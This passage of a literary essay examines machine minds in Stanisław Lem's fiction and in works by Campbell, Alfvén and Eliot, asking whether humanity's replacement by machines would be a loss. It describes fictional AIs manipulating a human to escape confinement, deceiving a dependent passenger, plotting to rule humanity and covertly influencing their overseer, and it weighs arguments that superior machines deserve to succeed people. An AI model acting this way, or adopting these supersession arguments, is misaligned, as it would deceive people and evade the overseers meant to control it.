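The machine is also less indifferent than Lymphater says. It congratulates him, tells him not to be afraid and promises not to forget what he has done. This matters because his fear of redundancy depends on the machine answering questions. If it ignored us completely, philosophers would still have to solve their own problems. We would no longer be the cleverest beings on Earth, but we would need our work as much as before. Lymphater briefly wonders what would happen if the machine wanted nothing to do with people, then drops the subject. He goes on to describe a species so dependent on the machine that it stops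 thinking because it can always ask, much like the people in Forster's underground rooms.

Lymphater knows little that would answer the four questions from the start of the report. If he is telling the truth, the machine is more capable than people at every intellectual task, though it doesn't show that it can build anything. It wants nothing from people in general, but it seems to long for the second version of the formula and might need someone to build that. (The Spanish sentence could also mean that Lymphater longs for it, but the context favours the machine.) Krywak sees the machine as a forerunner of Golem XIV, the supercomputer in one of Lem's later books. The machine's wish for a greater successor appeared four years before the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines.

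The machine promises that people will survive, but there is no way to know whether the promise can be trusted. An indifferent machine would have no reason to break it until people interfered with it, and after that it would have no reason to keep it.

The last question is whether people will still decide anything important. Lymphater is sure that they won't, yet he himself decides to destroy the machine and does so. This gains humanity some time if the fourth premise is true and someone is certain to rebuild it. If the premise is false, he may have prevented its return permanently, but he will keep reading *Abstracts* every two weeks and never learn whether he has.

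## Lem's other machine stories: order, escape and unpredictability

Lymphater's machine needs nothing from people, obeys nobody and openly tells its maker what it is. Most of the machines in Lem's other stories of the 1950s and 1960s are different. A government machine follows its instructions to the letter, a confined computer needs a man's help to escape, and a ship's computer lies to its only passenger. Lem therefore treated humanity's supersession by machines as several problems, and a precaution against one may be useless against the others.

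### Which stories came first

Few of Lem's best-known machine stories appeared beside "Lymphater's Formula" in *The Book of Robots* (1961). Author Wars' catalogue entry *Księga robotów* lists voyages and memoirs of Ijon Tichy and a single new story, "Terminus", about Pirx, a spaceship pilot whose adventures are more realistic than Tichy's. But BookBrainz's *Terminus (Lem short story, Polish)* records that the magazine *Młody Technik* had already serialised "Terminus" in 1960. The story about Tichy's visit to Professor Corcoran first appeared in the collection, according to BookBrainz's *I (Profesor Corcoran)*. The contents list of Lem's *The Truth and Other Stories* gives the dates for "The Friend" and "The Hammer".

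| Work | First published | The machine or mind |
|---|---|---|
| "The Twenty-fourth Voyage" | December 1953, in a weekly paper | A ruler told to bring order |
| "The Friend" | 1959 | A confined computer |
| "The Hammer" | 1959 | A ship's computer |
| "Terminus" | 1960, as a serial | A repair robot |
| The Corcoran story | 1961, in *The Book of Robots* | Minds in boxes |
| "The Eleventh Voyage" | 1961, in *The Book of Robots* | Robots that hate humans |
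| *Return from the Stars* | 1961 | Discarded robots |
| *Solaris* | 1961 | A living ocean |
| "Doctor Diagoras" | By 1971, probably 1964 | Creatures that redesign themselves |
| *The Invincible* | 1964 | A swarm of tiny machines |
| "The Inquest" | 1968 | An android officer |

Lem wrote about a machine that destroys its subjects and another that tries to escape before he imagined an indifferent one.

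Lem had also begun to make fun of the robot revolt. According to Telltale Books' *The Eleventh Voyage*, the story of that name first appeared in *The Book of Robots*. In it, Tichy disguises himself as a robot to visit a planet whose robots hate human beings, and discovers that all of them are humans in disguise. They keep up the act because each takes the others for real robots, so being the first to take off the costume seems dangerous.

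### Perfect order

In "The Twenty-fourth Voyage", Tichy lands on a planet covered with patterns of shiny discs. The inhabitants had faced mass unemployment and had given all power to a machine that was supposed to bring harmony. The machine ended unemployment by turning them into the discs, which it arranged neatly across the landscape.

The literary scholar Jarzębski (2006), in *Modele ewolucji u Lema*, says that the Absolute Order of this story rejects all life as unavoidable mess. Shannon's measure of uncertainty shows how a machine could reach that conclusion without malice. Suppose a place is tidy when an official can say where everybody is. Someone who is equally likely to be in any of eight places adds three bits of uncertainty, so a thousand people who move about independently add 3,000. A disc that never moves adds none. A machine whose only instruction is to minimise the total therefore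 has a reason to prefer discs to people.

The inhabitants presumably wanted order so that they could live better, but their instruction did not say that they should stay alive. Williamson's humanoids, whose orders at least mention guarding people from harm, keep their victims alive. In "Lymphater's Formula", Lymphater gave his machine no instructions at all, so he could not have made this kind of mistake, and better wording would not have helped him.

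The story is also political. Polish censors approved the first Tichy stories as a satire on capitalist society, and the unemployment fits that reading fairly well. Jarzębski instead connects the early voyages with Stalinism, because in each of them a supposedly rational authority forces one invented principle on creatures it doesn't suit. He concludes that the world should follow reason, but reason must also take account of the world. The disc machine had stopped doing so, and so had the people who thought a single principle could settle how everyone should live.

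*Return from the Stars* describes a gentler order that people impose on themselves. The astronaut Hal Bregg ages ten years on a very fast voyage and returns to find that 127 years have passed on Earth. Doctors now treat all children so that they grow up unable to kill. The treatment has ended war and murder, but it has also made most people unwilling to take risks, and hardly anyone sees the point of sending people to the stars.

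No machine made this decision, but the people of Bregg's new world have given up the wish to go and find things out, which Lymphater feared a superior mind would take from humanity. Lymphater assumes that people would go on exploring if nothing cleverer appeared, and the novel gives a reason to doubt that.

It is hard to say who has lost by the change. Those who have had the treatment are content, and Bregg, who hasn't, is unhappy partly because he misses dangers that killed several of his friends. Unlike the adults who introduced the treatment, their descendants can't compare both ways of living, because they received it before they were old enough to have an opinion.

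### A locked computer and its friend

The computer in "The Friend" has a more practical difficulty because it can't leave the building. It belongs to a large electronics company and has no connection with the outside world, though people can put questions to it and read its answers.

The narrator, a young man who helps at a short-wave radio club, knows nothing about this at first. A sad, nervous man called Harden comes to the club for parts and advice. He is building something called the conjugator for a friend he refuses to name. As Asymptote notes, the narrator works out that the word comes from the Latin for joining, but not what Harden wants to join. He grows fond of Harden and increasingly irritated by Harden's devotion to the friend.

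In Conill's account, Harden takes the narrator to the machine by a deliberately confusing route and does not let him see it. The narrator finds the place again by himself and learns that Harden is an engineer at the company and that the friend is its computer. The conjugator is meant to connect the computer to a human brain. When Harden switches it on, the narrator feels his mind merge with the machine's and expand enormously, much as mystics describe their visions. Harden dies, but the narrator survives because he had secretly sabotaged some of the parts.

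The company had blocked every cable, but the computer could still talk to people. It could not carry a coil of wire across town, so it got Harden to do it. A stronger door would not have stopped him, because he was allowed through it. Harden was lonely, and the secrecy probably helped the computer, since a colleague who knew about the project might have asked what it was for.

Critics disagree about what the computer wanted. Sobota (2023), in *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa*, says it uses a human being as an extra sense organ, which reverses the usual relation between a person and an instrument. Conill thinks it wants to convert the physical world into material for computing and make humanity serve that expansion. The conjugator supports Sobota's reading more directly, since it would give eyes and ears to a machine with no senses. But a computer could want eyes and ears as a first step towards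 almost any goal, so the two readings may describe different stages of the same plan.

Lymphater's machine has its own way of sensing the world and doesn't need to persuade anybody. The machine in "The Friend" is weaker, so it has to deal with people by learning what they want and using it. Harden is not redundant while the machine needs him, and he would still have been useful to it if the plan had worked, perhaps as a sensing device like a microphone.

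### Machines that lie

In "The Hammer", an astronaut spends a long voyage alone with his ship's computer. It looks after him, talks to him pleasantly and runs everything so well that he gets bored and tries to trick it into making a mistake. Then he discovers that it has betrayed him. When he confronts it, the computer pleads, "I can be everything for you", and he calls it a metal box. He accuses it of wanting him to die there beside it, which suggests that it deceived him to keep him as company.

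If he is right, this computer is far from indifferent. It is also polite, patient and apparently fond of him, so he would have seen none of the signs of hostility that people look for in a machine.

The astronaut has no source of information independent of the computer. If a passenger wanted to check the ship's speed, and the speedometer, star charts and clock all reported through the computer, the three readings would agree whether or not they were true. A simple sextant that the computer couldn't alter would be more useful than all three. Asymptote connects the danger with the machine's smoothness, because people could take apart the early computers they had built by hand, while the astronaut deals only with a voice.

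Pirx meets a more ambitious deceiver in "The Inquest". He commands a test flight with a crew of humans and androids, and nobody will tell him which are which. Sobota describes an anonymous letter sent to Pirx by one of the androids, which hopes to rule humanity. The android writes that most human concerns mean nothing to it, though it likes music. It also says that it has no moral principles but would no more commit a robbery than use a microscope to crack nuts. It seems to object to robbery only as a waste of its abilities, so it might still commit one if its need were great enough.

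The android later steers the ship into danger, expecting Pirx to give the order a sensible commander would give, which would kill the humans on board. The plan fails because Pirx hesitates and says nothing. Lem seems to enjoy letting indecision save the crew. Hesitation is a poor general defence, though, since an android with a better model of Pirx would have predicted it. Lymphater's machine, which can read its maker's thoughts, would not have made that mistake.

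### Minds at human mercy

Tichy finds Professor Corcoran in a laboratory full of boxes, each containing an artificial mind that believes it is a person with a body. A drum of recorded signals supplies everything these minds see, hear and touch. This gives Corcoran complete control over them. Unlike the computer in "The Friend", they can't plan an escape, because they don't know there is anything to escape from.

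A mind in such a box could try to work out its position by weighing the evidence. The rule for doing so is

new odds = old odds × P(E | box) / P(E | real)

where E is what the mind observes, and the two probabilities say how likely that observation would be in a box and in a real world. Suppose it starts with odds of one to nine that it is in a box, and then sees a sunset. If the recordings are perfect, it is just as likely to see that sunset in either case. The fraction is one, and the odds are still one to nine. A thousand more sunsets won't change them, and neither will greater intelligence.

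Only a flaw in the recordings could help. Even then, the mind would have to convince the others, who have seen nothing odd. Corcoran tells Tichy that one of the boxes has guessed the truth and is a madman in its own world.

Lymphater's machine is very sure of its knowledge, but if somebody were supplying its signals, it could be equally sure and entirely wrong. Corcoran accepts that the same applies to him. Krywak writes that Corcoran built the boxes because he wanted to feel like God, and then realised that he might be a mind whose own creator had cut himself off. If the recordings were perfect, Corcoran could not rule this out, but they would give him no evidence for it either.

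The robot in "Terminus" is far simpler than Corcoran's minds. Pirx takes command of an old ship that a swarm of meteors wrecked nineteen years earlier. Its crew died in separate cabins as their oxygen ran out, tapping messages to one another in Morse code. Only the ship's repair robot survived. It now seals leaks around the reactor, and Pirx notices that its hammering spells out the dead men's messages, though the robot doesn't know it is doing this.

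Pirx taps a question and gets a frantic answer. A simple recording could not respond to him, so the robot is doing more than replaying the past. But the answer is weak evidence that anyone is there, because suffocating men ask who is calling and beg for help, and scraps of such messages would seem to answer almost any question. Pirx decides to have the robot scrapped, although it still does its job properly. He may be ending a torment, killing what is left of several people, or throwing away a faulty tool.

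Lymphater did not have to wonder about this, because his machine argued with him in complete sentences. Kirkus Reviews found most of the stories in a Pirx collection conventional, but singled out "Terminus" as foreshadowing Lem's later work. In "Terminus", nobody intended to make a mind, so no rule about what engineers may build would have prevented one.

Bregg comes across many such cases in *Return from the Stars* when he visits a scrapyard where old robots lie in piles, waiting to be melted down. Conill compares them to the damned in Dante, because they keep going over the jobs they used to do. Some insist there has been a mistake, and say they are human beings who fell ill and came to believe they were robots.

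In this scene the machines are the redundant ones, and people have thrown them out for that reason. People would not want a superior machine to apply the same standard to them. The pleas don't prove that the robots suffer, since a robot could repeat words it had heard. But hardly anyone in Bregg's society, which has cured itself of violence, seems to have asked whether the scrapyard counts as violence.

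### When the mind doesn't answer

*Solaris*, from the same year, has no machine in it, but it goes further than any of these stories in showing how hard it is to understand another mind. An ocean that covers a planet makes enormous, complicated shapes and sends the scientists who study it living copies of people from their memories. Kris Kelvin, a psychologist, meets a copy of his dead wife. The scientists have filled a library with theories and still can't say whether the ocean is experimenting on them, giving them presents or doing something that has no human equivalent. Jarzębski says that Lem's explorers give the unknown their own features because they can compare it only with what they know. Lymphater's machine is vastly superior to people but explains itself in their language, while *Solaris* suggests that people may not be able to expect such an explanation from another mind.

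Doctor Diagoras, who lives in Crete and has quarrelled with the rest of his profession, sets out to build something equally foreign. He thinks engineers care so much about obedience that they never make anything new. In "The Accident" (1965), Pirx similarly reflects that designers cripple robots so that they can't compete with people. Diagoras refuses to limit his machines this way, and his motto is that there is no cybernetics without the unpredictable.

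Conill explains that Diagoras gives each creature the ability to rebuild itself, by its own standards, whenever it fails at a task it has set itself. He chooses not to know what the tasks are. His creatures try to escape before they do anything else, so he keeps them in underground bunkers of concrete and steel and kills the dangerous ones with liquid oxygen.

Diagoras tells Tichy that nobody will ever know why the creatures want freedom. We credit a dog with feelings because it resembles us, he says, but we are less sure about a lizard and have no idea about an insect. Teaching the creatures to speak wouldn't help. People understand each other when they use words such as "fear" because their brains are alike, and a creature with a different kind of brain might use the word for something else.

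He may be too pessimistic. Even if it is impossible to know what the creatures feel, it could be fairly easy to explain what they do. Whatever a creature is trying to do, it will probably have more room, material and time to do it outside a bunker that its maker may flood with liquid oxygen. Creatures with quite different aims would therefore all try to escape.

Diagoras's latest creatures are made of a fungus-like substance that organises itself and solves problems. He keeps two of them apart in metal cylinders with very thick windows, but finds that they communicate whatever barrier he puts between them. They do this through Diagoras himself, influencing his behaviour without his noticing. Harden at least knew that he was helping his friend, whereas Diagoras thinks he is running an experiment on the creatures.

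Krywak says the creatures kill Diagoras, but Conill calls the ending open. Krywak also counts Diagoras among the inventors who merely copy nature. That seems harsh, because Diagoras started a process without knowing where it would lead, whereas Lymphater followed a formula with exactly two solutions.

Diagoras gave up more control than he had to. A good chess program makes moves that its programmer could not have predicted, some of them new to everyone, but the programmer knows that it will keep to the rules and try to win. Diagoras could likewise have fixed his machine's aim and left only the means open. He left both open, and then needed bunkers for protection. He could reply that a machine with a fixed aim can only give new answers to old questions, and he would have a point. But then better engineering could not remove the danger, because it comes from the freedom he was trying to create.

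### Winning without intelligence

Unlike these machines, which all have some sort of mind or seem to, those in *The Invincible* have none, and they beat a spaceship full of soldiers and scientists. The ship has come to the desert planet Regis III to look for another ship that disappeared there. The crew finds the missing ship, but nearly everyone from it is dead, and some of the men had forgotten how to eat.

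The scientists' best guess is that an alien ship left robots on the planet millions of years ago, and that these robots fought over metal and energy and evolved by natural selection. Dneprov's crabs grew larger as they competed on their island, but the winners on Regis III were insect-sized flying machines that live on sunlight. Each is nearly helpless alone. When something threatens them, they gather into a cloud and produce a magnetic field strong enough to wipe the memory of a person or a robot.

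A rule that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 helps to explain how such small machines could win. When everyone on each side can attack at once, the fighting strength of a side is roughly

strength = quality × number²

so numbers count for much more than quality. A big robot that is 10,000 times as good in a fight as one of the insects is an even match for only a hundred of them, because 100² is 10,000. If the metal in the robot would make a million insects, the robot is the worse design. The rule fails where only a few insects can reach the robot at a time, as in a narrow tunnel, but Regis III is mostly open desert.

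Intelligence is even a weakness there, because the cloud attacks memory and an insect has almost none to lose. The crew sends out the Cyclops, its most powerful machine, which has an antimatter cannon and an electronic brain. The cloud scrambles the brain, and the Cyclops turns back towards its own ship, so the crew has to destroy it.

"Lymphater's Formula" assumes that whatever replaces us must be a greater mind. Lem was still interested in that idea in his 1964 book of essays, *Summa Technologiae*, where Jarzębski finds a story in which reason uses human beings as a temporary vehicle, moves into machines and eventually spreads through whole galaxies. In *The Invincible*, published the same year, selection instead favours lesser minds. The robots that arrived on the planet were presumably much cleverer than the swarm that wiped them out.

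This leaves people with fewer options than Lymphater had. He could talk to his machine, and it made him a promise, though the promise may have been worthless. Nobody can bargain with the swarm or frighten it. Rohan, the ship's second-in-command, walks alone into its territory to look for four missing men, and comes back convinced that the crew should leave the planet as it is. They can do so safely because the insects can't build a spaceship, but if the swarm had evolved on Earth, people would have had nowhere to go.

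## Whether being superseded is a loss

Hardly anyone would call the swarm on Regis III an improvement on the robots it wiped out, since winning fights is the only thing it does that a reader could admire. Lymphater's machine is a harder case because it seems to be better than people at the things they are proudest of. If such a machine replaced us, we would certainly lose something, but it is less obvious that the world would be worse. Some writers of the period thought people should welcome such an heir, while George Eliot imagined one that nobody could want.

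### Campbell's heirs

In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a machine called F-2 tells how humanity ended. By 2538 machines contentedly do all the necessary work, and most people spend their time on games and athletics. A few people still do science, and they work well with the machines because they make wild guesses that are often right, while the machines reach the same answers slowly and without mistakes.

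Then invaders from another star sweep the Earth with a green ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines fight to save their makers. They build a better scientist, F-1, which builds F-2, and F-2 manages to shield the last two people, Roal and Trest.

Roal isn't bitter. He calls the machines the children of men, free from disease and able to improve overnight. He says chemicals might come together by accident and start life, but no accident could produce a machine that copies itself, so life had to come first and build one. In his view, man has now done this, and was always a parasite, first on plants and then on his own machines. Lymphater's machine makes much the same claim about people, but Roal is himself a man. F-2 promises to complete the dreams of the human race, and later creates a being of pure force, which sends the invaders home instead of destroying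 them.

Campbell makes this heir easy to welcome, because the invaders do the killing and nobody in the story has to choose between people and machines. But the population had already fallen from nearly ten billion in 2100 to two million in 2500, halving about every 33 years, and Campbell never explains why. At that rate, only two people would have been left after another 650 years or so, even without an invasion.

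### A history of the world for computers

The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén gave people a less flattering role in *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), which he published under the name Olof Johannesson. His daughter Inger had asked him for a fairy tale for her five-year-old son, who was tired of Winnie the Pooh. According to Triple Canopy's essay *The Tale of the Big Computer*, Inger rejected a first draft in which two engineers and a woman with red lips discuss the future of society. Alfvén started again and wrote the book as a history narrated by someone living long after computers have taken over.

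The historian begins with geology. The poets of that age believe the young Earth tried to produce computers directly, by sorting the right minerals out of its rocks. This proved too difficult, so nature produced life as an intermediate step. In this account, nerves were an early sort of wiring, and mammals outlasted the dinosaurs because they were closer to computers. Humanity's true greatness is that it alone was clever enough to see what evolution was for.

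People turn out to be incapable of running a society, though. The historian compares the problem to forecasting the weather by hand. A three-day forecast is useless if it takes more than three days to work out. A government that studies society and then reforms it is similarly too late, because new inventions have changed society in the meantime. Only computers are fast enough to keep up. The historian calls this a proven theorem, but computers would also speed up invention, so they would have to keep ahead of changes they were causing.

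Officials in charge of reorganisation abolish one kind of job after another, until only their own are left to abolish. According to one theory, they then fight each other for control of the central computers, in a battle that may last less than a second. The power fails and most of humanity dies. The survivors rebuild, decide that people can't be trusted with anything important, and let the computers repair and reproduce themselves.

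By the historian's day, people live in comfort and do nothing a computer couldn't do. Supercomputers are calculating whether society "can afford mankind". The historian expects them to keep some people, as people kept some horses after the invention of the engine, and closes with "We shall all live happily ever after."

Much of this is satire. The historian says that by the start of the computer age only "gangsters, politicians, and soldiers" still practiced killing, and he treats Parkinson's Law, the joke that offices grow whether or not they have any work, as a great discovery. In the story, polite people never say that anyone "manufactures" a computer. Most of these jokes mock officials and human vanity. People had long said that nature existed for their sake, and Alfvén makes the reasoning look silly just by replacing "man" with "computer".

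It is harder to tell what Alfvén thought of the computers. Triple Canopy describes the book as neither utopian nor dystopian, or as both at once. A historian of technology at KTH, the Stockholm university where Alfvén had been a professor, reads it as a warning. In a 2024 appeal on the funding site Manifund for money to republish the book, the historian writes that the people in the story "are simply no longer needed for anything". But the composer Karl-Birger Blomdahl, who was planning an opera of the book with Alfvén, told a press conference in 1967 that he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer".

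The historian's praise for the machines is poor evidence of Alfvén's own opinion. Triple Canopy takes the historian, who narrates the story, for a computer, which would have an obvious interest in telling it this way. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Johannesson, Olof* allows that the narrator might be a human being, who would have good reason to be polite about the machines while waiting for them to decide whether to abolish him.

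### Eliot's silent planet

George Eliot had described a much bleaker succession almost ninety years earlier. *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), the second-last chapter of her last book, is an argument between two friends. Trost, whose name is German for consolation, expects machines to do all the unpleasant work and free people for higher things. The narrator, Theophrastus, worries about the people who aren't fit for higher things.

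He starts with jobs. He has seen a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins one by one and reject the light ones, and he has heard of "a machine for drawing the right conclusion". *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) argues that Eliot had in mind the "Logical Piano", which the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons built in the 1860s. The Computer History Museum's *Logical Piano Lessons* describes it as a box with a keyboard that mechanically solved the problems a user entered.

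Suppose the user enters that all iron is metal and that all metal conducts electricity. A thing may or may not be iron, may or may not be metal, and may or may not conduct, which makes eight combinations. The machine strikes out the two in which something is iron but not metal, and the two in which something is metal but doesn't conduct. Only one of the remaining four includes iron, and in that one the iron conducts.

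Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath* (2026) quotes a passage in which Jevons thought that machinery could in theory rival the most practised mathematicians. Theophrastus expects somebody to improve the machine until it can also find true premises. That is a much bigger step, because Jevons's machine would have worked just as smoothly with false ones.

Trost replies that machines are our slaves, or in effect stronger limbs, and will stop when we stop. Theophrastus reminds him that Trost also expects machines to need less and less looking after, and says they might end up feeding and repairing themselves, and reproducing by splitting or budding. By then people will be in no state to compete, and natural selection will eliminate them. Most will have become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" for lack of anything to do, with few and sickly children, and the clever ones will have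 ruined their nerves trying to follow what the machines are doing.

Butler believed that Eliot had taken all this from *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she had read Darwin within days of publication and could well have reached the idea herself. In any case, she changed the ending. Butler admired his imagined machines for having no greed or guilt, while Eliot's have no feelings. In their parliament, one machine settles the budget by discharging a current into another machine, without ill will. There will be "mute orations, mute rhapsodies", and no consciousness "even to enjoy the silence".

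Theophrastus supports this with an idea much discussed at the time. In 1874 Thomas Huxley had argued that consciousness is a by-product of the nervous system and affects our actions no more than a steam whistle affects a locomotive. If he was right, a machine could do everything we do without being conscious. But if pain had no effects, it would be an odd coincidence that people complain of it so accurately. Even if consciousness does affect what we do, though, some other mechanism might have the same effects in a machine, so Eliot's planet remains possible.

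Theophrastus does not speak for Eliot. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Eliot was satirising both Theophrastus and Trost, and that neither reasons well. Trost looks forward to a London where somebody presses a brass button to clear the rubbish and the former scavengers contemplate the origins of epic poetry. Theophrastus doesn't understand the machines but concludes that they must drive people out. Small thinks Eliot foresaw very accurately how people would argue about machines. At the end Theophrastus says that nobody really believes his premises. This weakens the essay as a prediction, but a reader can still ask whether such a planet would be worth having.

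### What would make an heir welcome

Roal's welcome combines several claims: the machines are abler than people and therefore worth more, they have experiences, and they will carry on something that people cared about. He also assumes that the people they replace have no competing moral claim. A small change to one of the stories can test each of these points.

Greater ability doesn't make a being more valuable. The invaders in Campbell's story arrive with better weapons and a source of energy that Earth's scientists have failed to tap for six hundred years. If ability determined value, their victory over the machines would have been good news, and Roal plainly doesn't think so. We don't value people by their ability either, and a hospital doesn't let one patient die because another is better at mathematics.

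Campbell's machines apply this rule to one another. After F-1 makes F-2 and breaks down, F-2 observes that F-1 could be repaired, but decides "It is not worth it, my type is better" and dissolves it. Later, F-2's first attempt at a being of pure force turns the same argument on F-2, telling it that things made of matter are inefficient, and opens fire. F-2 destroys it and builds a friendlier one. If each generation is worth keeping only until a better one arrives, the same is true of the successor that humanity is supposed to make way for.

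A defender might answer that moral ability is what counts. Alfvén's historian says that computers are better than people because they have never wanted power, but the same is true of any object that can't want anything. Campbell's last machine is a more convincing example, because it could destroy the invaders and lets them go. But a machine that good would probably not want people to disappear for its sake, so its goodness is a reason for people to live beside it rather than be replaced by it.

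We can test whether experience matters by imagining two versions of F-2 that leave exactly the same record. One feels the contentment it describes, and the other feels nothing. Most people would say that in the second case nearly everything of value ended with Roal and Trest. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either, and someone who agrees might find some value in Eliot's silent rhapsodies. But Moore's argument compares two empty worlds, so it doesn't show that a beautiful empty world would be worth giving up an inhabited one.

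Campbell simply makes his machines conscious. In Alfvén's book, people used to say that humans had souls and computers did not. Then researchers discovered brain circuits involved in judgement and initiative, and some people decided that the soul was connected with these. Engineers built the same circuits into computers, and talk of the soul died down. This argument is reasonable if the wiring is what matters, because the same wiring should then have the same effect in a computer as in a brain.

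But the historian adds that the circuits also make a computer break off its work and start calculations of its own, so engineers put plenty of them into machines that write poetry and none into machines that run important organisations. If the circuits have anything to do with feeling, the machines in charge of the world are the ones that feel least. Theophrastus expected consciousness to vanish because it was useless, but Alfvén's story suggests a more practical reason, that it might make a worker unreliable.

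Someone who can't tell whether the heirs feel anything might still be tempted to gamble. Replacing people raises the expected value of the future if

p × V > H

where p is the chance that the heirs have experiences, V is what their lives would be worth if they do, and H is what human lives would be worth. If V is ten times H, the gamble needs a chance of more than 10 per cent. If V is a million times H, anything over one in a million will do. So a large enough guess about V can outweigh almost any doubt, which is a good reason to distrust the method. It also counts only totals, as though it made no difference who lived the lives.

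F-2 promises to continue human dreams, but it is unclear whose. Most people in 2538 cared about games, and F-2 continues the physics. When it writes its account about 125,000 years later, it is about to die and is the last being that remembers the war. In Robert Moore Williams's story "Robots Return" (1938), which *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* summarises, robots visit Earth looking for their origins and are surprised to learn that human beings designed them, so they can hardly have been carrying on our plans on purpose. Yet our own remote descendants may forget us just as completely, and their lives could still be worth living. Continuity may comfort the people who are leaving more than it adds value to what comes after them.

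In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal proposed a closer kind of continuity. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and expected people to replace parts of their bodies with artificial ones. If they did this gradually, they could remember each earlier stage, and nobody would have to die to make room. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* notes that Bernal also thought humanity might divide into a technological branch and a natural one. In that case the technological branch would not need to replace anybody.

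Suppose F-2 could have shielded all two million people, but only by delaying the arrival of the being of pure force by a year. Nearly everyone would want F-2 to shield them, and probably still would if the delay were a thousand years. So existing people seem to have a claim to their lives, however excellent their successor would be.

Alfvén's supercomputers could avoid this by killing nobody and only preventing births. It is harder to say whom that would wrong, but unlike the horses in the historian's comparison, some people have plans that depend on future generations. Those who want children would have a complaint, and so would anyone whose work makes sense only if others come later, such as a forester planting oaks.

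The historian also says that people now live like parasites on the computers, and Roal uses the same word. Calling people parasites assumes that what the machines produce belongs to the machines. But people built the first ones to live off them, so they are no more parasites than a retired couple living in a house they built.

### Lymphater's side

Lymphater would agree with most of what Roal says. He believes that his machine thinks, is superior to him and will know far more than people ever could. He still sides with his own species and pours acid over the machine. Krywak considers this act beyond moral judgement, but there is much to say both for and against it.

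The best argument that Lymphater was prejudiced is that the machine had done nothing wrong. It had just promised not to hurt people. We accept that parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but not that they may kill the stranger's child to keep their own at the top of the class. Lymphater's act is uncomfortably close to the second case, since he was mainly protecting people's share in discovery. If he had murdered a human genius for making other mathematicians redundant, we wouldn't call it loyalty. If his excuse is that the victim was only gels in a container, he is relying on a difference in material, which seems no more relevant than a difference in skin color.

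Loyalty, on the other hand, doesn't usually depend on rank. Parents wouldn't exchange their child for a cleverer one. Eliot follows "Shadows" with an essay that Small takes to be much closer to Eliot's own voice. It defends people's attachment to the culture they were born into, however imperfect, against the hope of merging all cultures into one. The philosopher Bernard Williams later made a similar case for loyalty to the human species. He imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better off without us, and he thought the only question left for a human would be which side to take.

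Attachment of this kind is a good reason to want humanity to continue, but it doesn't give anyone permission to kill. Lymphater's better defence is that the decision wasn't his to make alone. If he had left the machine running, he would have settled everyone's future in one night, and he thought this could never be undone. He didn't consult anyone about destroying it either, but destroying it left the question open, because the machine expected someone to build another. It also told him that the delay made no difference to it. If that was true, he harmed it less than he would have harmed a person who wanted to live.

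Lymphater would have had a much easier case eleven years earlier, when he could still have chosen not to build the machine. Someone who decides not to build a superior being does it no wrong, because it doesn't exist. Lymphater built his out of curiosity, and began to ask whether people could live with it only after it had spoken to him.

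## What Lem anticipated and what he did not

Lymphater feared a machine that no real engineer could have built in 1961. Engineers have since built machines that outperform people at much intellectual work, and some readers credit Lem with predicting them. In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Brown (2026) lists virtual reality, web searches and machine intelligence among the things Lem anticipated, and finds large language models in two of his fictional works.

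*What Did Lem Think Over?* (Dzida, Jędrejek and Łukasik, 2022) cites a Polish web page on thirteen of Lem's prophecies that came true. It is hard to judge how impressive thirteen is without knowing how many failed, because a list of successes makes any author who wrote enough look prescient. If a writer makes 200 guesses about the future and each has a one in ten chance of looking right by luck, about twenty will look right. That is plenty for an admiring article, and hardly anyone will write about the other 180.

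Lem can be credited with more predictions if loose matches count. He coined the word "ariadnology", presumably after Ariadne, whose thread led Theseus out of the labyrinth. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) calls it his term for search-engine optimisation, but following a thread through a labyrinth is more like searching than like getting a web page noticed. Some matches are only coincidence. In *A for Andromeda*, a BBC television serial of autumn 1961 by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot, a sinister international company called Intel takes an interest in a very powerful computer, seven years before the real chip maker took that name in 1968.

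An idea should therefore count as an anticipation only if it was specific, uncommon at the time, and right for roughly the reason the author gave. Lem's idea of virtual reality does well by this standard. In *Summa Technologiae*, his 1964 book on the future of technology, he described "phantomatics", machines that would feed a person artificial sensations and, unlike a film, respond to what the person did. The first head-mounted computer display came four years later. Dzida and colleagues report one practical problem that Lem missed. People tend to feel sick when a headset shows them moving but they sense from their muscles and joints that they are standing still.

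### A mind not copied from the brain

Lymphater complains that everyone who wants to build a thinking machine copies the human brain. By 1961 this was unfair to real engineers. Alan Turing had asked in 1950 whether machines might think very differently from us, and in 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that improved by playing against itself and copied no part of a brain. In fiction, the scientists in *A for Andromeda* build their computer from instructions in a radio signal from space, so it isn't modelled on a human brain either.

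Lymphater rejects the brain because it has to learn, which he considers a handicap. He is equally scornful of learning machines. When he tells the old ant specialist Shentarl about his plan, Shentarl bluntly concludes that Van Gaelis, who has spent ten years on a machine that learns, can get only electronic idiots that way. Lymphater hesitates, then agrees.

This is the worst prediction in the story. Every leading AI system of 2025 and 2026 is a machine that learns, and from more material than any brain could take in. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or about 11 trillion words. Someone who read 30,000 words a day for seventy years would need nearly 15,000 lifetimes to read them all. These systems also consist of artificial neurons, which began in the 1940s as simplified models of the brain's nerve cells.

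They still don't think quite as we do. Brown points to their "jaggedness", meaning that a system may solve a problem that most people can't and then fail at one that a child could do. Lem was right that a powerful artificial mind need not resemble a human one, but others had said so before him, and the reason he had Lymphater give was wrong.

### Systems that nobody designs in detail

If Lem ever shared Lymphater's contempt for learning, he had dropped it by 1964. In *Summa* he imagined an "intelligence amplifier" that people could treat as a "black box", without knowing how it worked, because they cared only about the results. He pointed out that we are such boxes ourselves, since we use our brains without being able to see how they work.

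None of this was entirely new. Ashby's textbook, available in Polish since 1961, had discussed black boxes and the amplification of intelligence. Turing had said in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often have very little idea what was going on inside it.

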